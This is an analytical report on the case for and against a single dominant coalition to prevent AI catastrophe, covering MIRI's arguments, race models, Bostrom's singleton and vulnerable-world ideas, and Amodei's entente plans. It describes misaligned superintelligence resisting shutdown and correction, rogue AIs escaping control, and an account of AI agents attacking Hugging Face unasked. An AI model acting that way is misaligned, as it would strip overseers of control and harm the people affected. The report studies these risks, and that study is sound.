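# Global dominance by a single coalition as a way to avert AI catastrophe: the case, the objections and the alternatives

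## What a dominant coalition is, and what it is supposed to prevent

In debates about the risks of advanced AI, a dominant coalition is a group of states or organisations able to stop anyone on Earth from doing what it forbids, at least where AI is concerned. No such coalition exists. Some people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe think humanity will survive only if one forms. Others think such a coalition would be at least as bad as the danger it removes.

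Suppose the members of a coalition monitor the trade in specialised chips and the large data centres, and can stop any laboratory in the world from training a system they judge dangerous. Suppose also that Indonesia never joined. If the coalition's judgement is sound, it may save an Indonesian citizen's life, and everyone else's. She also lives under a rule that neither she nor her government agreed to, made by people she cannot vote out. If a university in Bandung tries to train a forbidden system, the coalition will cut off its chips or destroy its computers, even if the Indonesian government objects. The dispute is over whether the protection justifies the power, and whether she could be protected without it.

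### The catastrophe

In this report, AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, brought about by advanced AI. The AI research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, lists extinction, a disempowerment of humanity that leaves the future substantially worse, and dictatorships made unusually repressive and long-lived by humans' use of AI. This report's definition leaves out dictatorship because some humans would remain in control, and because many critics fear that a dominant coalition would itself become a long-lived dictatorship. Counting dictatorship among the dangers a coalition averts would settle part of that dispute by definition.

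*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of danger into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AIs, meaning systems that escape human control. Advocates of a dominant coalition are mostly worried about rogue AIs, and see the race as the reason nobody would stop development in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, states that fear starkly in *The Problem* (2025). The paper starts by observing that machines that match people at a task usually go on to surpass them. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game, trained without human games, and could far outplay any human after three days. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI therefore expects human-level AI to be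 followed quickly by superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

MIRI next argues that a system able to complete a long and difficult project must keep steering towards the result when something gets in its way. MIRI counts this as pursuing a goal, whether or not the system has feelings. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a goal in this sense because it finds another plan when one is blocked. For almost any goal, being shut down or rewritten is a setback, while money, computers and influence help. On this view, a superintelligence with a goal its makers did not intend would resist correction and compete with humans for resources, even if it bore them no ill will.

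MIRI also thinks the goal would very probably be one that the makers did not intend, because engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They run a training procedure that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and quite different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which rewarded only reproduction but produced people who like sugar, a taste that helped them choose food until people invented sweets. Developers usually fix such mismatches after trying a system and seeing it fail, but a superintelligence's first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix it.

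MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10 per cent over twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments, but in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. These are personal judgements, and the difference between Hinton's two figures suggests how imprecise they are. In 2025 MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades.

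Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, found the thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that the book does not settle: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The case for a coalition depends on the same questions. If alignment proves easy, or if humans could beat a rogue system, one reckless laboratory does not endanger everyone, and there is much less reason to want a coalition with power over every laboratory. If years of lesser accidents come first, governments may find milder remedies in time.

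### The power

Much of the vocabulary for a power on this scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

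A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, even if the machine did little beyond guaranteeing security and went almost unnoticed in daily life. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton with no ruler, such as a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep the code and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually the whole world acts on it. He was willing to call that an agency too, in a broad sense, provided the code prescribed enough to produce coordinated action. World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one type of singleton. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race in which each side has reasons to continue but all of them end up worse off.

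A dominant coalition that dealt only with AI would fall short of Bostrom's definition, because it would not control countries' taxes or borders. It is less clear whether such a narrow power is possible. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that a singleton could be a specialist, able only to hold evolutionary competition in check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he was not even sure what that would mean. Another participant pictured an AI that would interfere with human development only where it threatened existential catastrophe, and thought that its interventions would look more like interdiction or sabotage than war.

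A similar doubt applies to coalitions. To wreck a data centre in Bandung against Indonesia's will, the members must be able to gather intelligence inside the country and get past its defences. The coalition's rules may concern only AI, but its members could use those abilities for much else. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips might need less ability to interfere, for as long as nobody else could make them.

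One way to gain such power is to win a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals completely. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also notes that domination may require much more than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every attack, including attacks that nobody can make yet. An AI could destroy humanity and itself in the same disaster without a decisive advantage, but a coalition that meant to prevent every such disaster indefinitely might well need one.

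It is hard to say how large the lead must be. The reading group considered an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would bring it to ten trillion dollars, which Christiano noted is still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise, to one trillion, would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement too strong, since overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano thought a firm that grew rich gradually was more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to conquer anyone, so a small group's chances depended on a fast and unexpected jump in ability. A bloc of rich states might need a far smaller gain, because it already holds a large share of the world's output and weapons, and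 nobody is in a position to confiscate them.

The group's favourite historical example was the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that disease had helped the Spaniards and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. If they are right, the conquerors led a coalition, and the example is weaker evidence of what superior technology can do than it first seems.

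A group can also reach a dominant position by agreement. Bostrom thought that support for a singleton might grow after a catastrophe that showed the harm done by failing to coordinate, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. Current proposals take both routes. Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain and use a clear lead in powerful AI. Under an enforced halt, the major powers, including rivals, would agree to ban superintelligence and would apply the ban to non-members too.

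### How it differs from more familiar arrangements

A hegemon is the strongest state of its time. Other states often defer to it, but they can also defy it. In 2006 the United States had no military equal, yet it failed to stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb. An alliance such as NATO commits its members to defend one another and claims no authority over anyone else. An ordinary treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a rule set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A dominant coalition claims authority over outsiders without their consent and has the power to enforce it. A world state would also have authority over everyone, and in every field of government. An Indonesian would be a citizen of a world state, possibly with a vote, but would be a foreigner to a coalition that didn't include Indonesia.

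Four questions bring out the differences between real and proposed arrangements.

| | Who belongs? | How did it gain its power? | What does it cover? | Can anyone end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation regime | About 190 states; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined | A treaty opened in 1968, backed by inspections and sanctions | Nuclear weapons and materials | Any member may leave on three months' notice |
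| US-led bloc | The United States and the allies it accepts | A lead in AI and chips, turned into military superiority | AI at first, possibly everything | Its members, if they choose; outsiders only by catching up |
| Joint US–China ban | The two powers and whoever joins them | A bargain between rivals, then pressure on everyone else | Superintelligence only, on paper | Either power, by leaving |
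| World government | Everyone | Consent or conquest | Everything | Only from within, if its constitution or its weakness allows |

Only the nuclear non-proliferation regime exists, and it is not dominant. India and Pakistan tested bombs outside the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. People can still reasonably call the regime a success, because a handful of extra nuclear states has not so far caused a global catastrophe. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a regime for AI would have to prevent every failure of that sort.

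A ban that either power can leave is easy to end if it turns oppressive, but it can just as easily collapse when one of them sees an advantage in breaking it. World government removes that weakness. The forum post *Singleton* argues that a single government would reduce most of the large risks to humanity and make workable rules on AI at least conceivable, but it counts a stable world tyranny armed with mass surveillance as an existential risk in itself. One commenter doubted that a single government would even improve safety, since conflicts between states might return as conflicts between factions inside one state. That objection is weaker against a ban on AI training, which needs only effective policing and can survive many disputes about other issues.

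### Everyone, a majority or a few

Plans to avert AI catastrophe also differ in how many people must cooperate, and Yudkowsky (2008) sorted them on this basis in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so a single defector can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as the voters of a country or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and will in one place to do a particular job. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies impossible and majoritarian ones sometimes workable, given decades. He thought local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing global politics.

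In his view, the choice among these depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do, not on anyone's preference. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of friendly AIs (his term for AIs that are good for humanity) can hold off a hostile minority, then it is enough for most laboratories to behave well. Legislation can help with that even if it does not prevent every mistake.

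Suppose instead that the first AI to cross some threshold, such as the point where each improvement it makes to itself helps it make the next, decides the outcome for everyone. A hostile AI would wipe out humanity, while a friendly one would keep hostile rivals from arising. One project would then have to build a friendly AI on the first try, before a less careful project crossed the threshold. Yudkowsky planned for this case and called the technical challenge extremely difficult.

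His hopeless case is a world in which one AI could destroy humanity despite every friendly AI's efforts, and no AI could stop people from building more. Everyone would have to refrain from building such an AI for ever. He compared building more AIs to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later.

Yudkowsky thought that a plan to halt a technology altogether tends to fail because it needs everyone's cooperation. A dominant coalition is meant to avoid this problem by requiring only its members to agree and making other states and laboratories obey. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some technologies may devastate any civilisation unable to police everybody, supports a similar conclusion. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has moved some way in the same direction. In 2008 he hoped that one project would build a friendly AI before anyone built a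 hostile one; by 2025 MIRI was calling on governments to halt development. But the coalition's members still have to be persuaded, and winning over several great powers is the kind of majoritarian effort that Yudkowsky thought takes decades. MIRI's own forecast is that there may be less than two decades left.

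## The argument that only one dominant power could prevent catastrophe

People can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting a dominant coalition. To want one, they must also think that nothing weaker would work and that such a power could arise soon enough. The full argument has five premises:

1. If many states and companies develop advanced AI as they please, the likely result is AI catastrophe.
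2. One failure anywhere is enough to cause it.
3. So something must restrain every developer for as long as the danger lasts.
4. Only a power that nobody can defy can do that.
5. Such a power can arise in time.

If all five claims are true, a dominant power could save humanity and nothing else would. Someone might accept this and still oppose creating such a power, for example because it could turn into a lasting tyranny.

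### Free development ends in catastrophe

MIRI argues for the first premise on the grounds that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. Competition is a separate worry, because a team that knows how to be careful may still skip precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

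In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe rather than disastrous. Teams may also feel enmity. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

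Suppose there is full enmity between teams and skill levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody knows anyone's skill, not even their own, two teams will each choose a caution of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams will each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 per cent. A team with no rivals would choose a caution of 1.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's skill. The second-best team has nothing to lose, so it gives up all caution. To stay ahead, the best team must then limit its caution to the size of its lead in skill. With two teams, that lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. With five, the lead averages one sixth and the chance rises to 83 per cent. *Racing to the Precipice* presents it as surprising that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's abilities.

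These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The danger is greatest when taking risks improves a team's chances more than skill does, and it is unclear which matters more in real laboratories. Better relations between teams can reduce the danger as much as having fewer teams. Where nobody knows anyone's skill, four teams that consider a rival's success half as good as their own run the same 50 per cent risk as two teams that are bitter enemies. The lone team is safe only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that enough caution removes the danger. If MIRI is right, even a careful monopolist would fail, and only halting development would help.

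Many people who worry about AI would not call catastrophe likely. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century, from all causes together. The size of the risk matters because a dominant power would bring dangers of its own. If it removed nine tenths of the risk from AI but had a 5 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster, someone who puts the original risk at 50 per cent would expect the total to fall to about 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent would expect the total to rise to about 5 per cent, and should oppose the plan even if the other four premises are true.

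### One failure is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and they have been lucky not to draw a black one so far. For example, nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, somebody in almost every large city would sooner or later have done it.

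The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes.
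- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is far below an AI catastrophe, so his hypothesis could be true even if AI never threatens humanity's survival. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

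| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives |
| 2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C |
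| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as a Type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to a more reckless competitor. AI would become a Type 1 vulnerability if small groups could one day build superintelligence cheaply. It could also be Type 0 if all developers cooperated but still misjudged the danger. A dominant coalition would not help in that case, because its own scientists might misjudge the danger too.

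A simple calculation makes the case for limiting the number of developers look strong. If ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing disaster every year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). For a single developer with the same yearly risk, it is about 10 per cent.

But the risks are unlikely to be independent, because laboratories use similar methods and hire each other's staff. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method they all use is harmless, and a 10 per cent chance that it gives each of them a 10 per cent chance of disaster every year. Each developer's risk in the first year is still 1 per cent. Over ten years, the combined risk is about 10 per cent with ten developers and about 6.5 per cent with a single developer. Going from ten developers to one therefore reduces the risk by less than 4 percentage points,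 compared with more than 50 in the first calculation.

A single developer might also be more careless than the ten. It would have no need to hurry, but it would also have no rivals to expose its mistakes. At a yearly risk of 5 per cent, its chance of causing disaster over the decade would be 40 per cent. On this calculation, a monopoly is safer only if its yearly risk stays below about 9.6 per cent, the level at which it would be as dangerous as the ten independent developers together. A coalition that let nobody build superintelligence would avoid this problem, but someone might still evade the ban.

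Whether one failure would cause a catastrophe also depends on what defences exist. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He points out that the laws of physics do not determine whether such recipes exist. A molecule that starts a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can fight it. Similarly, one rogue AI might not be fatal in a world that had prepared for it.

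Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis. It is the idea that even in the semi-anarchic condition, humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire abilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. To show how hard a danger might be to notice, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown, and with sands of magnesium under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would think a worldwide fire absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one. The example shows only that such a danger is possible, and Bostrom does not claim more. He considers it an open question whether his own hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

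### Restraint must cover everyone while the danger lasts

If one developer can cause catastrophe, restraining all the others does little good. That developer need not be malicious. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which affects people who share the same goals but judge the evidence differently. When any one of them can act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for the rest. If enough people can act alone, even a very unwise decision becomes likely.

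It is harder to say how long the restraint must last. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology and closes when people can afford adequate protection. If no protection is possible, it stays open permanently, and a monopoly that lowers the yearly risk only delays the disaster. After a century, the careful developer with a 1 per cent risk each year reaches the same 63 per cent total risk as the ten developers. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, the total risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent.

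Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom, objects that restraint also delays defences, such as better vaccines and protective equipment that could make an engineered virus much less dangerous. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster progress in many fields makes it more likely that the antidote arrives first or soon afterwards. His critics reply that a defence must be not only invented but also in place everywhere and all the time, while a single use of a weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe. For superintelligence, the antidote would presumably be a reliable method of alignment, or well-aligned AIs able to stop hostile ones. Faster research might produce either sooner, but it would also hasten the arrival of superintelligence.

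Bostrom prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, to stopping technological development altogether. He thinks a complete halt is hardly realistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that Bostrom leaves too much to luck. He proposes that researchers map how possible technologies depend on one another, identify the catastrophic ones (Bostrom's "black balls") in advance, and avoid developing them. A good enough map would allow governments to restrict only a few lines of research. AI would be a hard test of this approach, because the same research can make a system both more capable and easier to control.

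### Only a power that nobody can defy is enough

Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls requires two things the world lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse. Policing matters most against easy nukes, while governance matters most against a safe first strike. Some dangers call for both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every government would have to watch its citizens, and something would have to compel the governments that refused.

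Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI programs interpret the recordings as they come in and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can send police or a drone. If the system cost about 140 dollars per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For governance, his main historical evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

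He also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be sufficient. This is close to the fourth premise, but he qualifies it heavily. His argument gives a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of a policy but that other reasons may outweigh, and its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He lists serious drawbacks of surveillance and global governance but does not weigh them or judge whether the world would be better off with either. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with modest steps such as closer oversight of biological laboratories.

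There is also a gap between Bostrom's conclusion and the premise, because he asks what would protect civilisation against a wide range of black balls, including ones nobody has imagined. A coalition concerned only with superintelligence might need much less surveillance. As long as training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor data centres instead of individuals. If training became cheap enough for a small group to do in secret, a ban would need something closer to the Panopticon.

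Tabarrok thinks a global surveillance state would raise the total risk, even if survival were all that mattered. Its rulers could protect humanity only while they kept power, so they would have reason to crush dissent and hold back any technology that might create rivals. They would also want the best weapons and the most capable AI for themselves, and might search for black balls that everyone else was forbidden to pursue. They also might not solve a problem just because they could. Governments already have the power to end wasteful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies, yet many keep paying them because the recipients are better organised than the people who lose out.

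This is a serious objection to a coalition that plans to dominate through AI, since its members would be building the systems they feared. It is a weaker objection to a ban that also binds the members, provided they obey it. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and thinks moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could help.

Ćirković adds that surveillance might create more of the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father to persecution in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, and Bostrom's reasoning suggests the effect would be limited. Because it is uncertain whether a new weapon would need one user or thousands to devastate civilisation,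 he estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. By the same logic, doubling their number would not raise the risk by much more than that.

Supporters of a single power also expect it to prevent wars, but civil wars might replace them. Tabarrok names the American Civil War and Japan's Sengoku period among the deadliest conflicts in history. Jebari and Adler partly answer this objection by arguing that only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. That is reassuring if rebels cannot capture the central arsenal. A faction that seized the dominant coalition's main data centres might also gain almost as much as a state that won the original race.

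The fourth premise is also false if something less drastic than dominance by one power could prevent catastrophe. Nielsen hopes that people could redesign markets and liberal institutions to reward protective technologies, perhaps with a tax on the dangers of AI, but he admits that he does not know how.

### Such a power can arise in time

Jebari and Adler offer the most direct support for the fifth premise. They define a world system of governance as a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, has accepted authority to settle disputes, and greatly eases cooperation. They think it would lower the risk of extinction, partly by ending the security competition that drives great powers to develop weapons recklessly. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax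 spores. They argue that ending this competition would also slow an AI arms race and make global regulation easier.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the gain would be large. A world state would be responsible for all of humanity, but the United States is already responsible for more than 4 per cent of it, so a world state's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about twenty times as strong. Jebari and Adler reply that the improvement would come mainly from ending rivalry between states rather than from making leaders responsible for more people. This seems right for AI, because governments that fear a rival may rush its development even when they care a great deal about their own citizens' survival.

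Jebari and Adler also think that such a system will probably emerge if humanity survives. Some realists, who explain world politics by states' search for security, expect nuclear weapons to force states to accept a common authority. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to have the same effect. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

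*Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) makes the boldest claim, that every arrangement short of a world state will eventually break down. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, thinks that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, sometimes enough to risk their own safety. Unequal recognition does not last, he argues, because those who lack it keep fighting for it and those who have it get little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on. States that recognise each other fight more limited wars and eventually band together against aggressors, but any of them can still leave. In Wendt's view, only a world state with a monopoly on legitimate violence could guarantee recognition to everyone.

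Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little besides death is beyond human choice. Even if Wendt is right that every alternative is unstable, the world might move from one unstable arrangement to another for a very long time. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks no state can dominate the globe because armies cannot easily project power across oceans. Jebari and Adler answer that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberwarfare have made the oceans less of a barrier.

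The system they describe may also be too weak for the fourth premise. They count a worldwide union like the European Union as an example, but Britain was able to leave the European Union. A superintelligence ban that any country could leave in the same way would not restrain everyone.

Timing is the larger problem. Wendt guesses that a world state will take about two hundred years, and Jebari and Adler expect a world system within a few centuries, but MIRI forecasts that superintelligence may arrive in less than two decades. Bostrom also notes that objections and holdouts can delay international agreements for decades, while the time between seeing a vulnerability and needing protection from it could be short, or even negative if people deny the danger until it is too late.

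A disaster short of catastrophe might make governments act faster, but nobody can count on one. If MIRI is roughly right about the date, a dominant power would have to come from the few governments that already have most of the chips, money and weapons, and they would have to start before the rest of the world agreed.

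## A coalition of democracies that takes and keeps the lead

The United States and its allies come closest to being such a coalition. Most of the firms that design the best AI chips, make the machines that produce them and train the leading AI systems are based there. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies use this position to take the lead in powerful AI and, if possible, keep it. He called this an "entente strategy", the title of a then forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

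### The plan of 2024

Amodei worried more about dictatorship than about rogue machines. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he saw no similar tendency to favour democracy or peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and autocrats benefit especially from better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to hold the advantage when powerful AI arrives. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies, and called it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

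The coalition would proceed in five steps:

1. Secure the supply chain for AI.
2. Scale up quickly, which means training ever larger systems.
3. Block or delay adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. Use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which is the stick.
5. Offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

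Amodei compared the last step to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become more isolated. Eventually they would do better to accept the same bargain as everyone else, giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy. He thought the lead might be temporary, but hoped the democracies could make it last. The result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He admitted that this would take extraordinarily wise decisions about when to offer incentives and when to use coercion.

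This version of the plan does little to prevent AI catastrophe. It determines who gets powerful AI first, but no step prevents a member from building a system that nobody can control, and the second step requires members to hurry.

### From speed to pacing

By January 2026, loss of control was first on Amodei's list of dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he rejected the view that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn on humanity, but he called the risk real. He kept the third step and made it more urgent. He argued that refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools to China was perhaps the most important single measure, because China was several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity and he expected powerful AI to arrive within those years.

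He also proposed a new use for the lead. He argued that denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years, and that democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the idea some support. In the version where two bitter rivals know each other's skill, a chip embargo that widened the lead from one third to two thirds of the range of skill would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 per cent.

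However, a company's ability to slow down depends on its lead over its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, which is also American, so holding China back does not allow either company to slow down. Amodei proposed to manage the race between American companies with a common legal framework and industry standards.

He also wanted limits on the coalition's own members. He ranked democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies as the fourth. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he wanted great caution over fully autonomous weapons.

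In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described something closer to an international organisation. Its members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and reject AI-powered repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would found the coalition, and less natural partners could join later if they met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. He also called for independent tests of the most capable models, and for governments to have the power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. These rules would restrain the members' own laboratories, which the 2024 plan did not. The Decoder, a German technology site, still compared the essay to a Cold War playbook.

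Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI down over the summer. In January he had called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI faster, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, with goals just as far from what its makers intended, could take over the entire internet.

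He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

The change is smaller than it seems, because pacing does not mean halting training and Amodei did not want to give up the American lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the September essay also calls for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's output. Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". In *AI slow down*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Kumari (2026) pointed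 out that moving too fast makes AI more dangerous, while slowing too much lets China catch up. A larger lead gives democracies more room to slow down and work on safety, so the new plan depends on the embargo at least as much as the old one did.

### Dominance or deterrence

Anthropic usually describes its aim as defensive. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said it wanted democracies to lead in AI and authoritarian states not to use AI to gain global military dominance. A country can deter attack without being dominant, since it only has to ensure that an attacker would lose more than it gained.

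Parts of Amodei's plan go further than deterrence requires. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and that a predominant coalition could contain them and limit their abuses of AI. Some of those abuses would be against their own citizens, whom a purely defensive alliance would not protect. He also found a balance of power between several countries with powerful AI inadequate, because each autocracy could still repress its own people and the balance might not last. The leading country could use each generation of AI to build the next and pull further ahead.

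He also doubts that nuclear weapons would preserve the balance, because powerful AI might find and destroy submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He gives this as a reason for democracies not to rely on their own nuclear deterrent, but it applies equally to China and Russia.

The coalition's power would depend on how much a lead is worth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If so, a coalition with a three-year lead would have a decisive strategic advantage, whatever its intentions. In May 2026, Anthropic thought the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That shorter lead might bring only better drones and faster research.

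Stefan Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, doubts that a lead in AI would decide so much. In *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks which abilities the lead would be in, and how a slightly better model becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals, engineers and logistics matter too. If he is right, the entente would be a strong alliance with good terms of trade, but it could not stop a determined great power from training a dangerous system. It would need the kind of advantage its rivals have most reason to fear to prevent AI catastrophe in the way the previous section's argument requires.

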